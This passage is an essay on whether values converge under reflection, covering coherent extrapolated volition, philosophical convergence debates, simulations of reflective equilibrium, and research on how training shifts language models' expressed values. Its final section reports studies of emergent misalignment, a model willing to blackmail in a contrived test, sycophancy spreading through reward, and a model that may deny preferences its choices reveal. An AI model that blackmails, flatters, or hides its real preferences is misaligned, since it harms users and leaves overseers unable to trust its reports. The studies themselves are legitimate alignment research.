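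It is hard to remove the ambiguity by specifying the right process of reflection, because the facts don't determine which process is right. For example, they don't determine how much weight reflective equilibrium should give to simple principles and how much to intuitions about cases. We could use the person's present preferences to choose the process, but these may conflict, and it is unclear why a preference about how to reflect should overrule any other preference. If we use the person's idealised preferences instead, the definition is circular. It also excludes very little, since someone brainwashed into being a paperclip maximiser could endorse the brainwashing.

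Carlsmith considers two ways to live with this. The first is to hope for convergence, where most processes and orders of learning lead to roughly the same values. Acting as if this were true seems to make sense only for people who are still undecided. Some might say that there is nothing to lose if it is false, but a reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that people with firm convictions might give them up for the arbitrary result of one process.

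The other response is to tolerate indeterminacy. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Similarly, a person's possible ideal selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. Where they nearly all agree, a person has good reason to listen. Their agreement rules out many worse options, though it doesn't settle whether to create the puppies or the machines.

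Carlsmith would treat these possible selves as advisers he can choose to follow or ignore. A friend of his worried that their ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. If so, what people would want with full information is something for them to consider, but it no longer defines what is good for them.

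### Acting only where wishes agree

Someone who does want to rely on idealised wishes needs to know how far to trust them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests some ways to measure this. It proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI that would not depend on its programmers' moral opinions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agree.

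His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. It is easy to say that Fred really wants box B. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what kind of AI he would want. Answering would take years of education, and different possible Freds would give different answers. Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how the second prediction is worse than the first:

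| Measure | What it describes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | Whether you will want a banana tomorrow depends on chance |
| Muddle | How far the wishes contradict themselves | You wouldn't want a banana if you got one, but you would complain if you didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to your present self, and how shaky the steps were that led to it | You would agree at once (short), only after long education (medium), or never understand it at all (long) |

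If the order of learning affects what someone ends up wanting, the same person could end up wanting different things, which is a problem of spread. Galaxy Joe's machines are a problem of distance. Every possible Carlsmith might end up wanting them, with no spread, and the present Carlsmith would still have no idea why. A single reliability score would not distinguish the two problems.

The AI should act most forcefully on wishes that many people share strongly, with little muddle or spread. Yudkowsky thinks a clear, strong preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. He also sets a lower standard for preventing things than for bringing them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies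 stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

Yudkowsky revised parts of this in the same essay. He came to think that the rules about how much agreement each action requires should not be fixed at the start, because fixed rules could make it too hard for people to replace the first procedure with a better one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, keeps the central condition that the AI acts to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

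Yudkowsky also partly answers the problem that it is circular to define wisdom as whatever people would call wisdom if they were wiser. People can start from their present selves, add knowledge and speed of thought, ask the resulting selves what wisdom is, and use the answer in the next round. This isn't circular because it has a definite starting point. He concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, and that a bird chirping at the programmers' window could change the distant future. He accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live.

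The order of the AI's own calculations may matter too. In the online discussion *CEV*, one participant proposes combining people's wishes first and extrapolating afterwards, because wishes diverge when extrapolated. Suppose one person gives animal welfare a weight of 0.2 and another gives it 0.9, and reflection would raise any weight above ½ to 1 and lower any weight below ½ to 0. If the AI averages first, it gets 0.55, which reflection raises to 1, so it protects animals. If it extrapolates first, it gets 0 and 1 and finds no agreement to act on.

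Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, and give up if that failed too. He insists that the AI try only a few alternatives and that a human check the result. These limits seem wise, because an AI that could try thousands of procedures would probably find one that produced agreement by luck.

### Would everyone agree?

Yudkowsky leaves open whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree. Some philosophers hold that they would, at least if the people were fully informed and rational. This convergence thesis is stronger than convergence within one life, since it also requires different people to arrive at the same wishes. If it is true, the order in which people learn things cannot affect the wishes they end up with.

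Michael Smith defends a version in *The Moral Problem* (1994). For Smith, saying that there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances means that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. If they wouldn't converge, there are no such reasons. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claims that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thinks these beliefs are about truths that hold whatever anyone wants. Enoch's watch therefore counts in Parfit's favour, since good conditions for reflection are useful when there is something independent to detect.

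Smith allows for differences in taste. If one person likes wine and another likes beer, they have reasons to go to different bars, because their preferences are part of their circumstances. But if a taste for cruelty can also be part of someone's circumstances, the agreement is trivial, and if it can't, Smith needs a reason to treat it differently from a taste for wine. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), Sobel argued that Smith had not given good grounds for expecting convergence.

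Sharon Street argues against convergence with the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula, who knows all the facts, makes no mistakes in logic and wants above all to torture people. Street thinks he has no reason to stop, because reasons depend on the values an agent starts with, although she thinks real human beings are very unlike him. She also argues that evolution shaped our starting values, so if our ancestors had lived like lions or social insects, we would probably reach different values on reflection. A defender of convergence can answer that wanting to torture people is itself irrational, but then convergence follows partly from the definition of rationality.

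Caligula is a single imaginary exception, so most real people might still converge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that such convergence is unlikely even if everyone survives, prospers and has superintelligent advisers. They think present agreement is misleading because much of it concerns goods that are useful for almost any purpose. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value only getting what they want both favour good health. With enough technology, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the two groups would then want different futures.

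MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk 10 metres in any direction must still be close, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. If each step has the same length and a random direction, the average squared distance between two walkers after n steps is 2n, so they are typically about 4.5 steps apart after 10 steps and about 45 after 1,000. Even if the kth step is only 1/k as long as the first, so that each walker settles down, the two typically settle about 1.8 times the first step's length apart, just as two Pólya urns typically settle at different proportions.

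Correcting factual mistakes does tend to bring people's views closer together, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to be good at correcting such mistakes. But they argue that ethics has many "free parameters" that facts may not settle. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral truths, nothing makes them choose the same answers. If there are such truths, everyone might discover them but find them too strange to want to act on.

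The argument about free parameters is strong if people must agree almost exactly on the best possible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they must, because they believe a future that differs slightly from the best one may lose most of its value. The argument is much weaker against the modest hope that people would agree about what to avoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that trade could partly replace agreement. If most people wanted an ordinary utopia and a minority wanted to maximise total happiness, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

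### Judging the route instead of the destination

If well-informed people can end up with different values, we can't use the endpoint to judge which changes of value were good. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that people really do change their values, by replacing old ones, adding new ones or refining those they have. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently. Otherwise, it is just the unfolding of a value the person already had. For example, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or come to think that only a powerful state can keep the peace. By this definition, if everyone were bound to converge on the same values, reflection would never genuinely change anyone's values.

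Ammann argues that genuine change is common because people have limited minds in an open-ended world. Nobody starts life with a view about every situation they might meet, so people sometimes have to form values about something new. In the next part of the same series, she argues that whether such a change is legitimate depends on the process, not on the resulting values. On this view, two people can begin alike, end up with opposite values, and both have changed legitimately. A change is legitimate, roughly, if the person was able to take part in it and question it. Someone who knows what the egoist novel does to its readers, discusses it with friends and could stop at any time can legitimately become an egoist, even though their altruistic former self would have hated the result. Recruits whom a cult isolates and exhausts have not changed legitimately, even if they are delighted with the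 result.

The test is difficult to state precisely. Carlsmith discusses the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This rules out a hypnotist who can make people believe anything. But people also become attached to their home town and family largely regardless of which ones they have, and few would call that illegitimate. The egoist novel passes Shulman's test because it works through its content, although an altruist may still regard it as brainwashing.

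Any standard for the process also needs a justification, so Carlsmith's questions about idealisation apply here too. They are less pressing, because a test of legitimacy only has to exclude some ways of changing values and need not pick out a single set of final values. People who disagree about almost everything can agree to exclude hypnosis and isolation. A cult would still pass such a test if it encouraged its recruits to read its critics, argue with its leaders and leave whenever they liked. Outsiders might think the recruits' new values badly mistaken, but they could not object to how the recruits had acquired them.

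## Reflection run as a computer program

Under Ammann's test, two people can both change their values legitimately and end up opposed, so it matters how often careful reflection would produce this result. Philosophers long debated this question using imaginary cases. More recently, some have written programs that simulate reflection with explicit rules, run them thousands of times from different starting points, and counted how often each outcome occurred.

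### Reflective equilibrium

The programs simulate reflective equilibrium, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts with judgments about what is right or wrong and looks for principles that explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises one or the other, and continues until they all fit together. John Rawls, who named the method, preferred a wide version in which the person also considers every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments, though he doubted that anyone could finish doing so.

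The method doesn't determine which side should give way in a conflict. Rawls acknowledged that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection might affect which principles they settle on, but he set the question aside. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people who follow the method perfectly may reach different equilibria because they start with different judgments. McPherson (2015), in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, argues that the order in which someone meets new arguments can substantially affect where they end up. There may then be no fact about what a person would believe in equilibrium, only facts about what they would believe after meeting the arguments in a particular order. McPherson adds, citing a 2004 paper by Daniel Bonevac, that formal procedures that avoid this problem typically have other objectionable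 features.

Testing the first criticism requires varying the starting judgments, while testing the second requires keeping them fixed and varying the route.

### Scoring a theory against judgments

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. An agent in their model considers a fixed list of sentences about one topic, linked by a fixed list of valid arguments. Its commitments are the sentences it currently accepts, which may contradict one another in ways that only the arguments reveal. Its theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, together with everything that follows from them. An achievement function scores each combination of commitments C and theory T, given the initial commitments C₀:

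Z = α_A A(C, T) + α_S S(T) + α_F F(C | C₀),

where the three weights add up to 1. Each of the other terms is 1 minus the square of a fraction:

- Account, A, measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts 1, and each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view counts 0.3. The fraction is this total divided by the number of sentences in the topic, leaving out negations.
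- Systematicity, S, rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. The fraction is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness, F, compares the agent's commitments with its initial ones. The fraction is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

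The agent first chooses the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. It breaks ties at random and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. Values can't drift forever in this model, but the agent never learns anything new, since it has all the sentences and arguments from the start.

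A full equilibrium is a combination with the highest possible score in which the agent accepts exactly what its theory implies. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives a small example based on an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The agent starts out judging that a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five. The agent has no view yet on a fourth sentence, the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle implies the judgments about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

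Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formulas then give these scores for some of the theories the agent could adopt first:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One must let five die if saving them requires killing one | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| All three judgments, as three separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
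| The judgments about the judge and the diverted trolley | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| The judgment about the diverted trolley alone | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

The agent adopts the principle, although it contradicts one of the judgments. If the agent keeps that judgment despite the contradiction, the score is 0.966. If it reverses the judgment and holds that the bystander must not divert the trolley, the score is 0.994, because giving up one initial judgment loses only 0.006 in faithfulness. The agent reverses the judgment. No further change improves the score, and the agent is in full equilibrium.

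With other weights, the agent could have kept all three judgments. For a state with all three to score higher than the one it reached, faithfulness would need more than four times the weight of systematicity. Philosophers disagree about how much priority a person's initial judgments should have, and some allow for a complete moral conversion. Beisbart and colleagues observe that whether the method is too conservative can't be settled until someone specifies the weights.

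In another of their examples, the agent's initial commitments fit two incompatible principles equally well. Two theories then tie at the first step, and the agent chooses between them at random. That choice decides which of two equally good equilibria it reaches, so its reflection is path dependent, but only because the scores are exactly equal.

### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

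Freivogel ran this model on 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences, their negations and five to eight arguments. The sentences were abstract symbols with no moral content. Each topic had two random sets of initial commitments, giving 26,000 starting points. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and Freivogel analysed only those, arguing that a flawed result can't count against the method.

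From 10,440 of the 13,621 starting points, or 77%, the agent could reach only one full equilibrium. From the others it could reach several, depending on how it broke ties, so agents with the same commitments, arguments and weights could reach different equilibria.

Agents that started differently agreed less often. In 648 of the 2,444 pairs where each agent had exactly one possible equilibrium (about 27%), both agents reached the same one. Freivogel calls this respectable, given that the starting commitments were random.

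Two agents with different views can also be compatible, if their commitments can be combined without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Some of this increase probably comes from agents removing contradictions in their own commitments, because an agent that contradicts itself is incompatible with everyone else. The agents' average similarity is better evidence that they moved closer together. It rose fairly modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reflection made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

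Freivogel thinks that systematicity produces most of the agreement, because few theories are both simple and wide in scope. Runs with other weights support this:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs that reached the same equilibrium | Pairs that ended compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 23% |

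Faithfulness also has much more weight in the third row, so low systematicity may not be the only reason for the disagreement. Two people who agree more because they both like simple theories have not necessarily come closer to the truth.

Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 of these topics and started an agent from every set of commitments that didn't include both a sentence and its negation. With seven sentences there are 2,186 such sets. In the median topic, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore rules out most combinations of views, but it didn't rule out any individual view. In all 30 topics, every sentence was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation. Freivogel replies that people who discover such disagreement have a reason to keep reflecting,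 as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends. This may be true of people, but agents in the model never learn of one another's views.

These percentages may not carry over to larger problems. Each additional sentence roughly triples the number of possible sets of commitments, and Freivogel expects a realistic question with a hundred or more sentences to produce more ties and more equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean's *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) later compared the original model with three variants over a wide range of weights and starting points. All four were good at making commitments consistent, but full equilibria were a fairly small share of the endings. In the variants with a linear score, small changes in the weights near certain "tipping lines" fundamentally changed the model's behaviour. The results depended so much on the set-up that the report draws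 no general conclusion about which variant is best. The 27% agreement is therefore best read as a figure for small random topics and one set of weights that Freivogel had chosen because they often led to full equilibria.

### One case at a time

People seldom start reflecting with every relevant sentence in front of them. They meet a new thought experiment, react to it, and adjust their principles if they have to. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated this kind of reflection in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. A case in their model is a string of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. With four features and a tolerance of 0.25, a case can differ in at most one feature.

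Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If the intuition agrees with the rule, or there is no intuition, the agent sorts the case by the rule and moves on. If they conflict, the agent has four options:

- move the central case
- change the tolerance
- suppress the intuition and follow the rule
- postpone the case and come back to it later

Once an agent accepts or rejects a case, the verdict is final, and every later change to its rule must be consistent with that verdict. If the agent postpones a case, it drops its intuition about that case before classifying it, so it considers each case at most twice. This guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium, in which its rule agrees with all its verdicts.

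An invented example shows how order matters. Suppose an agent's rule is that a lie is acceptable if it is close to a typical white lie, which is kind, harmless, trivial and unplanned. The agent's tolerance is 0.25, and it resolves conflicts by changing that number if it can. It will meet two lies. One, a family's elaborate cover story for a surprise wedding party, is kind and harmless but neither trivial nor unplanned, and it seems acceptable. The other, a small lie blurted out to humiliate a colleague, is trivial and unplanned but neither kind nor harmless, and it seems wrong.

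If the party lie comes first, the agent raises its tolerance to 0.5 to accept it. The rule then permits the humiliating lie too. The agent can't lower the tolerance again without reversing its verdict on the party lie, so it gives up its intuition against the humiliating lie and accepts both. If the humiliating lie comes first, the agent rejects it, in line with both its rule and its intuition. It then can't raise the tolerance far enough to accept the party lie without also accepting the humiliating one, so it rejects both. The rule, the intuitions and the way of handling conflicts are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come only from the order.

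An agent that moves its central case instead can respect both intuitions, whichever lie comes first. But the new central case could be either an important lie or a planned one, and agents that choose differently will disagree later, for example about a planned, trivial and harmless lie that isn't kind.

### Ten agents in separate armchairs

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran communities of ten agents that never communicated and counted how many different equilibria they reached. Agents that started with different rules reached close to ten. Agents that started with the same rule agreed more, but the number of equilibria grew as more cases came with intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule gave the agents another chance to diverge. Although more intuitions increased disagreement among these agents, they made the verdicts of the most permissive agents more coherent, since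 those agents became less likely to accept two cases that differed in every feature.

Agents that mostly changed their tolerance agreed with each other more than agents that mostly changed their central case, since a tolerance can only go up or down, whereas any feature of the central case can change. But some agents with a low initial tolerance lowered it so far that they accepted no cases at all, not even one identical to their own central case.

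The ten agents often reached a single equilibrium only if they shared nearly everything: their starting rule, their habits for resolving conflicts, the proportion of cases with intuitions, the order of the cases and a ranking of which features matter most. Even then, agreement wasn't certain, because an agent with a 94% disposition to move its central case still chose each of the other options 2% of the time, and these rare choices affected what it could do later. The agents diverged more when they met the cases in different orders.

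Kelly and McGrath considered whether people would converge if they began only with justified judgments. Baumgaertner and Lassiter represented this by giving all the agents the same rule, the same intuitions and the same order of cases, and found that this didn't guarantee agreement. They also made the intuitions systematic by requiring every case that seemed acceptable to share a particular feature. This helped when few cases came with intuitions but made no noticeable difference when many did.

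### What each model lets order affect

An agent in the model by Beisbart and colleagues sees every sentence and argument at once. At each step it compares all possible theories, or all possible sets of commitments, and it can reverse any earlier decision. The model always scores the agent's faithfulness against its original commitments, much as the robot in the corridor could always translate from its first model, so the score counts small concessions as they accumulate. In this setup, as Freivogel points out, ties are the only source of path dependence. The result is partly built in, because an agent that learns nothing along the way can't learn things in a different order. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about McPherson's worry, which concerns people who meet new arguments one after another.

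In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, the order of cases strongly affects the result, and this too is partly built in. Early verdicts are permanent, so the first few cases limit every later change to the rule, as precedent did for the agents that sorted bleggs. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say their simplifications favour the method, and infer that real people would find agreement even harder. That inference seems doubtful. Permanent verdicts help each agent reach an equilibrium, but they may also prevent agents from undoing the accidental early differences that separate them. An agent that could reopen cases might agree with others more often, although it might never finish.

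Reopening cases wouldn't always help. In the example of the two lies, an agent that can change only its tolerance has to violate one of its two intuitions. If it could reconsider both cases together, it would face a tie that neither the order in which it met them nor anything else would break. In examples like this, order decides a question that the agent's values leave open. Order does more harm when it leads an agent away from an equilibrium that fits its intuitions better.

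Neither model includes conversation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told one another their rules and verdicts would agree much sooner, as courts do when they follow precedent. But what they agreed on might still depend on which case was decided first.

### Order effects in people

Psychologists have found that people also judge some moral cases differently depending on which of a pair they consider first. To test whether training in philosophy protects against this, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people moral cases in different orders. The philosophers were just as susceptible as the others. In an experiment published in 2012, the order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

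This last effect is the most relevant to reflective equilibrium. If order changed only people's first reactions, they might correct the error when they looked for principles that fit all their judgments. But if people adapt their principles to the verdicts they have just given, the principles will carry the effect of order over to new cases. This is closer to Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model than to Beisbart and colleagues' model. However, people answering a questionnaire haven't reached an equilibrium, and unlike Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents, they can still change their minds about earlier cases.

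Defenders of the wide version reply that people can take psychology into account, for example by going through the cases in both orders or putting less trust in judgments that change with the order. This is sensible, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced order effects. The study doesn't show that a longer effort would also fail. A more direct test would give two groups the same cases in opposite orders, show each person all of their answers together, and invite them to revise both their judgments and their principles. If the groups still endorsed different principles after several rounds, the order would have had a lasting effect.

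## Language models whose expressed values shift with training

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get whatever values they have from training, whereas the simulated agents had only the views their programmers gave them. Researchers can save copies of a model during training, ask each copy the same questions and compare the answers. They can also repeat the training from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

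This evidence bears only indirectly on the three questions, which concern what happens to values when a world model improves. Training changes a model's knowledge and its dispositions together, because both depend on the same numerical weights. When the model's answers change, it is usually hard to tell whether it has learned something about the world or become inclined to answer differently. It is also unclear whether the answers reveal anything as stable as a value, so the experiments concern expressed values, meaning the preferences and stances that appear in a model's answers.

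Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it learns from example answers. Developers then train it to give answers like those that people or programs rate highly. They call this preference optimisation if the ratings compare pairs of answers and reinforcement learning if each answer receives a numerical reward, though the two overlap.

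### More capable models, more similar preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model choose between pairs of them by answering only A or B. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

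P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted others.

The fit improved with capability, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random choices would produce a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the prizes than those of smaller models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

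Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They compared different models at one time and didn't follow any single model as it learned, so the similarity may not be convergence. They suspect that the models agree because their pretraining data overlap. If so, the agreement doesn't show that knowledge leads every agent to the same values.

Models can also inherit traits from the models that write their training examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a Gemini model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The model was confused about dates and ready to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and they traced both traits largely to the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but deleting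 the prompts from the training data did not.

The convergence result is also open to doubt because the measured preferences may depend on the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that framing affects answers, so they present each pair of options in both orders and average the results. A model that always answers A then counts as indifferent, but the model is still forced to choose. When an option is something a program can't have, such as a pet parrot, its choice may reflect what people usually write about parrots. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the researchers say that it may deny such a preference if asked outright. They think the forced choices uncover its real values. One could equally conclude that GPT-4o expresses different values in different formats, in which case the coherence comes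 partly from the format.

### Narrow training, broad change

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it broadly misaligned, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Although the training had covered only code, the model gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or social views. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the effect differs from an ordinary removal of safeguards. Other researchers have produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

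They could even produce it with a single "rank-1 adapter", which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two lists of numbers to one table of weights. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

This seems to violate continuity, because the model learns little about the world but its expressed values change a great deal. As with parenthood, whether it does depends on how one measures the change in the model. Engels and Nanda discuss the "persona selection model", on which training in effect moves the model toward the sort of assistant that would give the example answers. An assistant that slips security holes into people's code is probably malicious in other ways. If the model now represents itself as that kind of assistant, its picture of one important thing, itself, has changed a lot, even if its knowledge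 of programming has not.

The same kind of spread can be beneficial. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) partly replicated an OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improves a model's behaviour on a range of alignment tests. They reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others.

It is less clear whether emergent misalignment builds up gradually or appears suddenly during fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closest to testing whether the path of training matters. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to look for a solution without the broad effects, but no strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict how aligned the model's answers would be after the narrow training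 from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. This suggests that the damage depends partly on dispositions the model already had. However, they varied the schedule for only one task and did not vary the order in which the model learned different things.

Small steps in the weights can produce abrupt changes in what an agent pursues. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives an example with a maze agent, not a language model. The agent's task was to reach cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and in a random place in the rest. In the first phase, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In the second, it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. An observer in the second phase might have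 concluded that the agent valued the corner, much as the coin-collecting agent seemed to value going right.

### Which stage sets the values?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values that language models expressed through the later stages of training. The researchers asked copies of four models, saved at different points in those stages, 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

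Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's answers quickly. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the rise came in the first 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, where about 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets are meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

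Preference optimisation then changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues used three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) with two standard datasets and described the resulting drift as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no stance's probability moved by more than 0.13 in their table, but it seems to understate the shift on climate change, where the probability of support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

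They suspected that these datasets have little effect because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually express the same values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they wrote 9,453 prompts' worth of pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, the probability of supporting immigration changed as follows:

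| Algorithm | Change in support | How the algorithm treats the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | Penalises departures from it |
| DPO | +0.53 | Measures progress relative to it |
| SimPO | +0.15 | Ignores it, and nearly stops once the preferred answer leads by a set margin |

In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, DPO amplified a stance that supervised fine-tuning had already made likely. When the researchers reversed the preferences, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. The effect of the same kind of training therefore depends on what the model learned before, which makes path dependence plausible. But supervised fine-tuning always came first, so the researchers can't tell whether it dominates because it comes early or because it is the stronger method. They would have to swap the stages to find out.

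Google DeepMind researchers similarly report that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They had not expected this, and they warn against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Other researchers find that reinforcement learning can change a model's traits considerably, even if the reward doesn't mention them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If the same answer always has the same amount of the trait, the average level T changes by

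ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two across the model's answers. Suppose that 40% of answers are flattering, and that a step multiplies their probability by 1.1 on average. The covariance is 0.04, and the share of flattering answers rises to 44%. It makes no difference whether the reward favours flattery or something that tends to accompany it.

The equation fits Bhatia and colleagues' results. If the preferred and rejected answers express the same stance, stance has almost no covariance with success, so preference optimisation should leave it nearly unchanged.

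Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, from 10% to 90%, and then tested the resulting models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

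The researchers call this sycophancy, but such evidence can't always show whether a model's values have changed. In training, a suggestion that is right half the time is more reliable than a random guess among four options. The model may have become more agreeable, or it may have learned that suggestions are usually good evidence and applied this belief in a test where it was false. In the second case, only an instrumental habit changed.

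A trait that spreads this way can seem to appear suddenly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, in which the log-odds of a behaviour, ln(p/(1−p)), rise in proportion to how much better its rewards are than those of the alternatives. Suppose the advantage stays constant and adds 0.1 to the log-odds at each step:

| Starting share | After 20 steps | After 40 | After 60 | After 80 | After 100 |
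|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% | over 99% |

Every step changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the share in the first row rises from 5% to 75% in 40 steps. The starting share matters a great deal if training stops at step 60 but very little if it continues to step 100. Across 318 training runs, predictions from a related equation for rewards had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains the developers observed.

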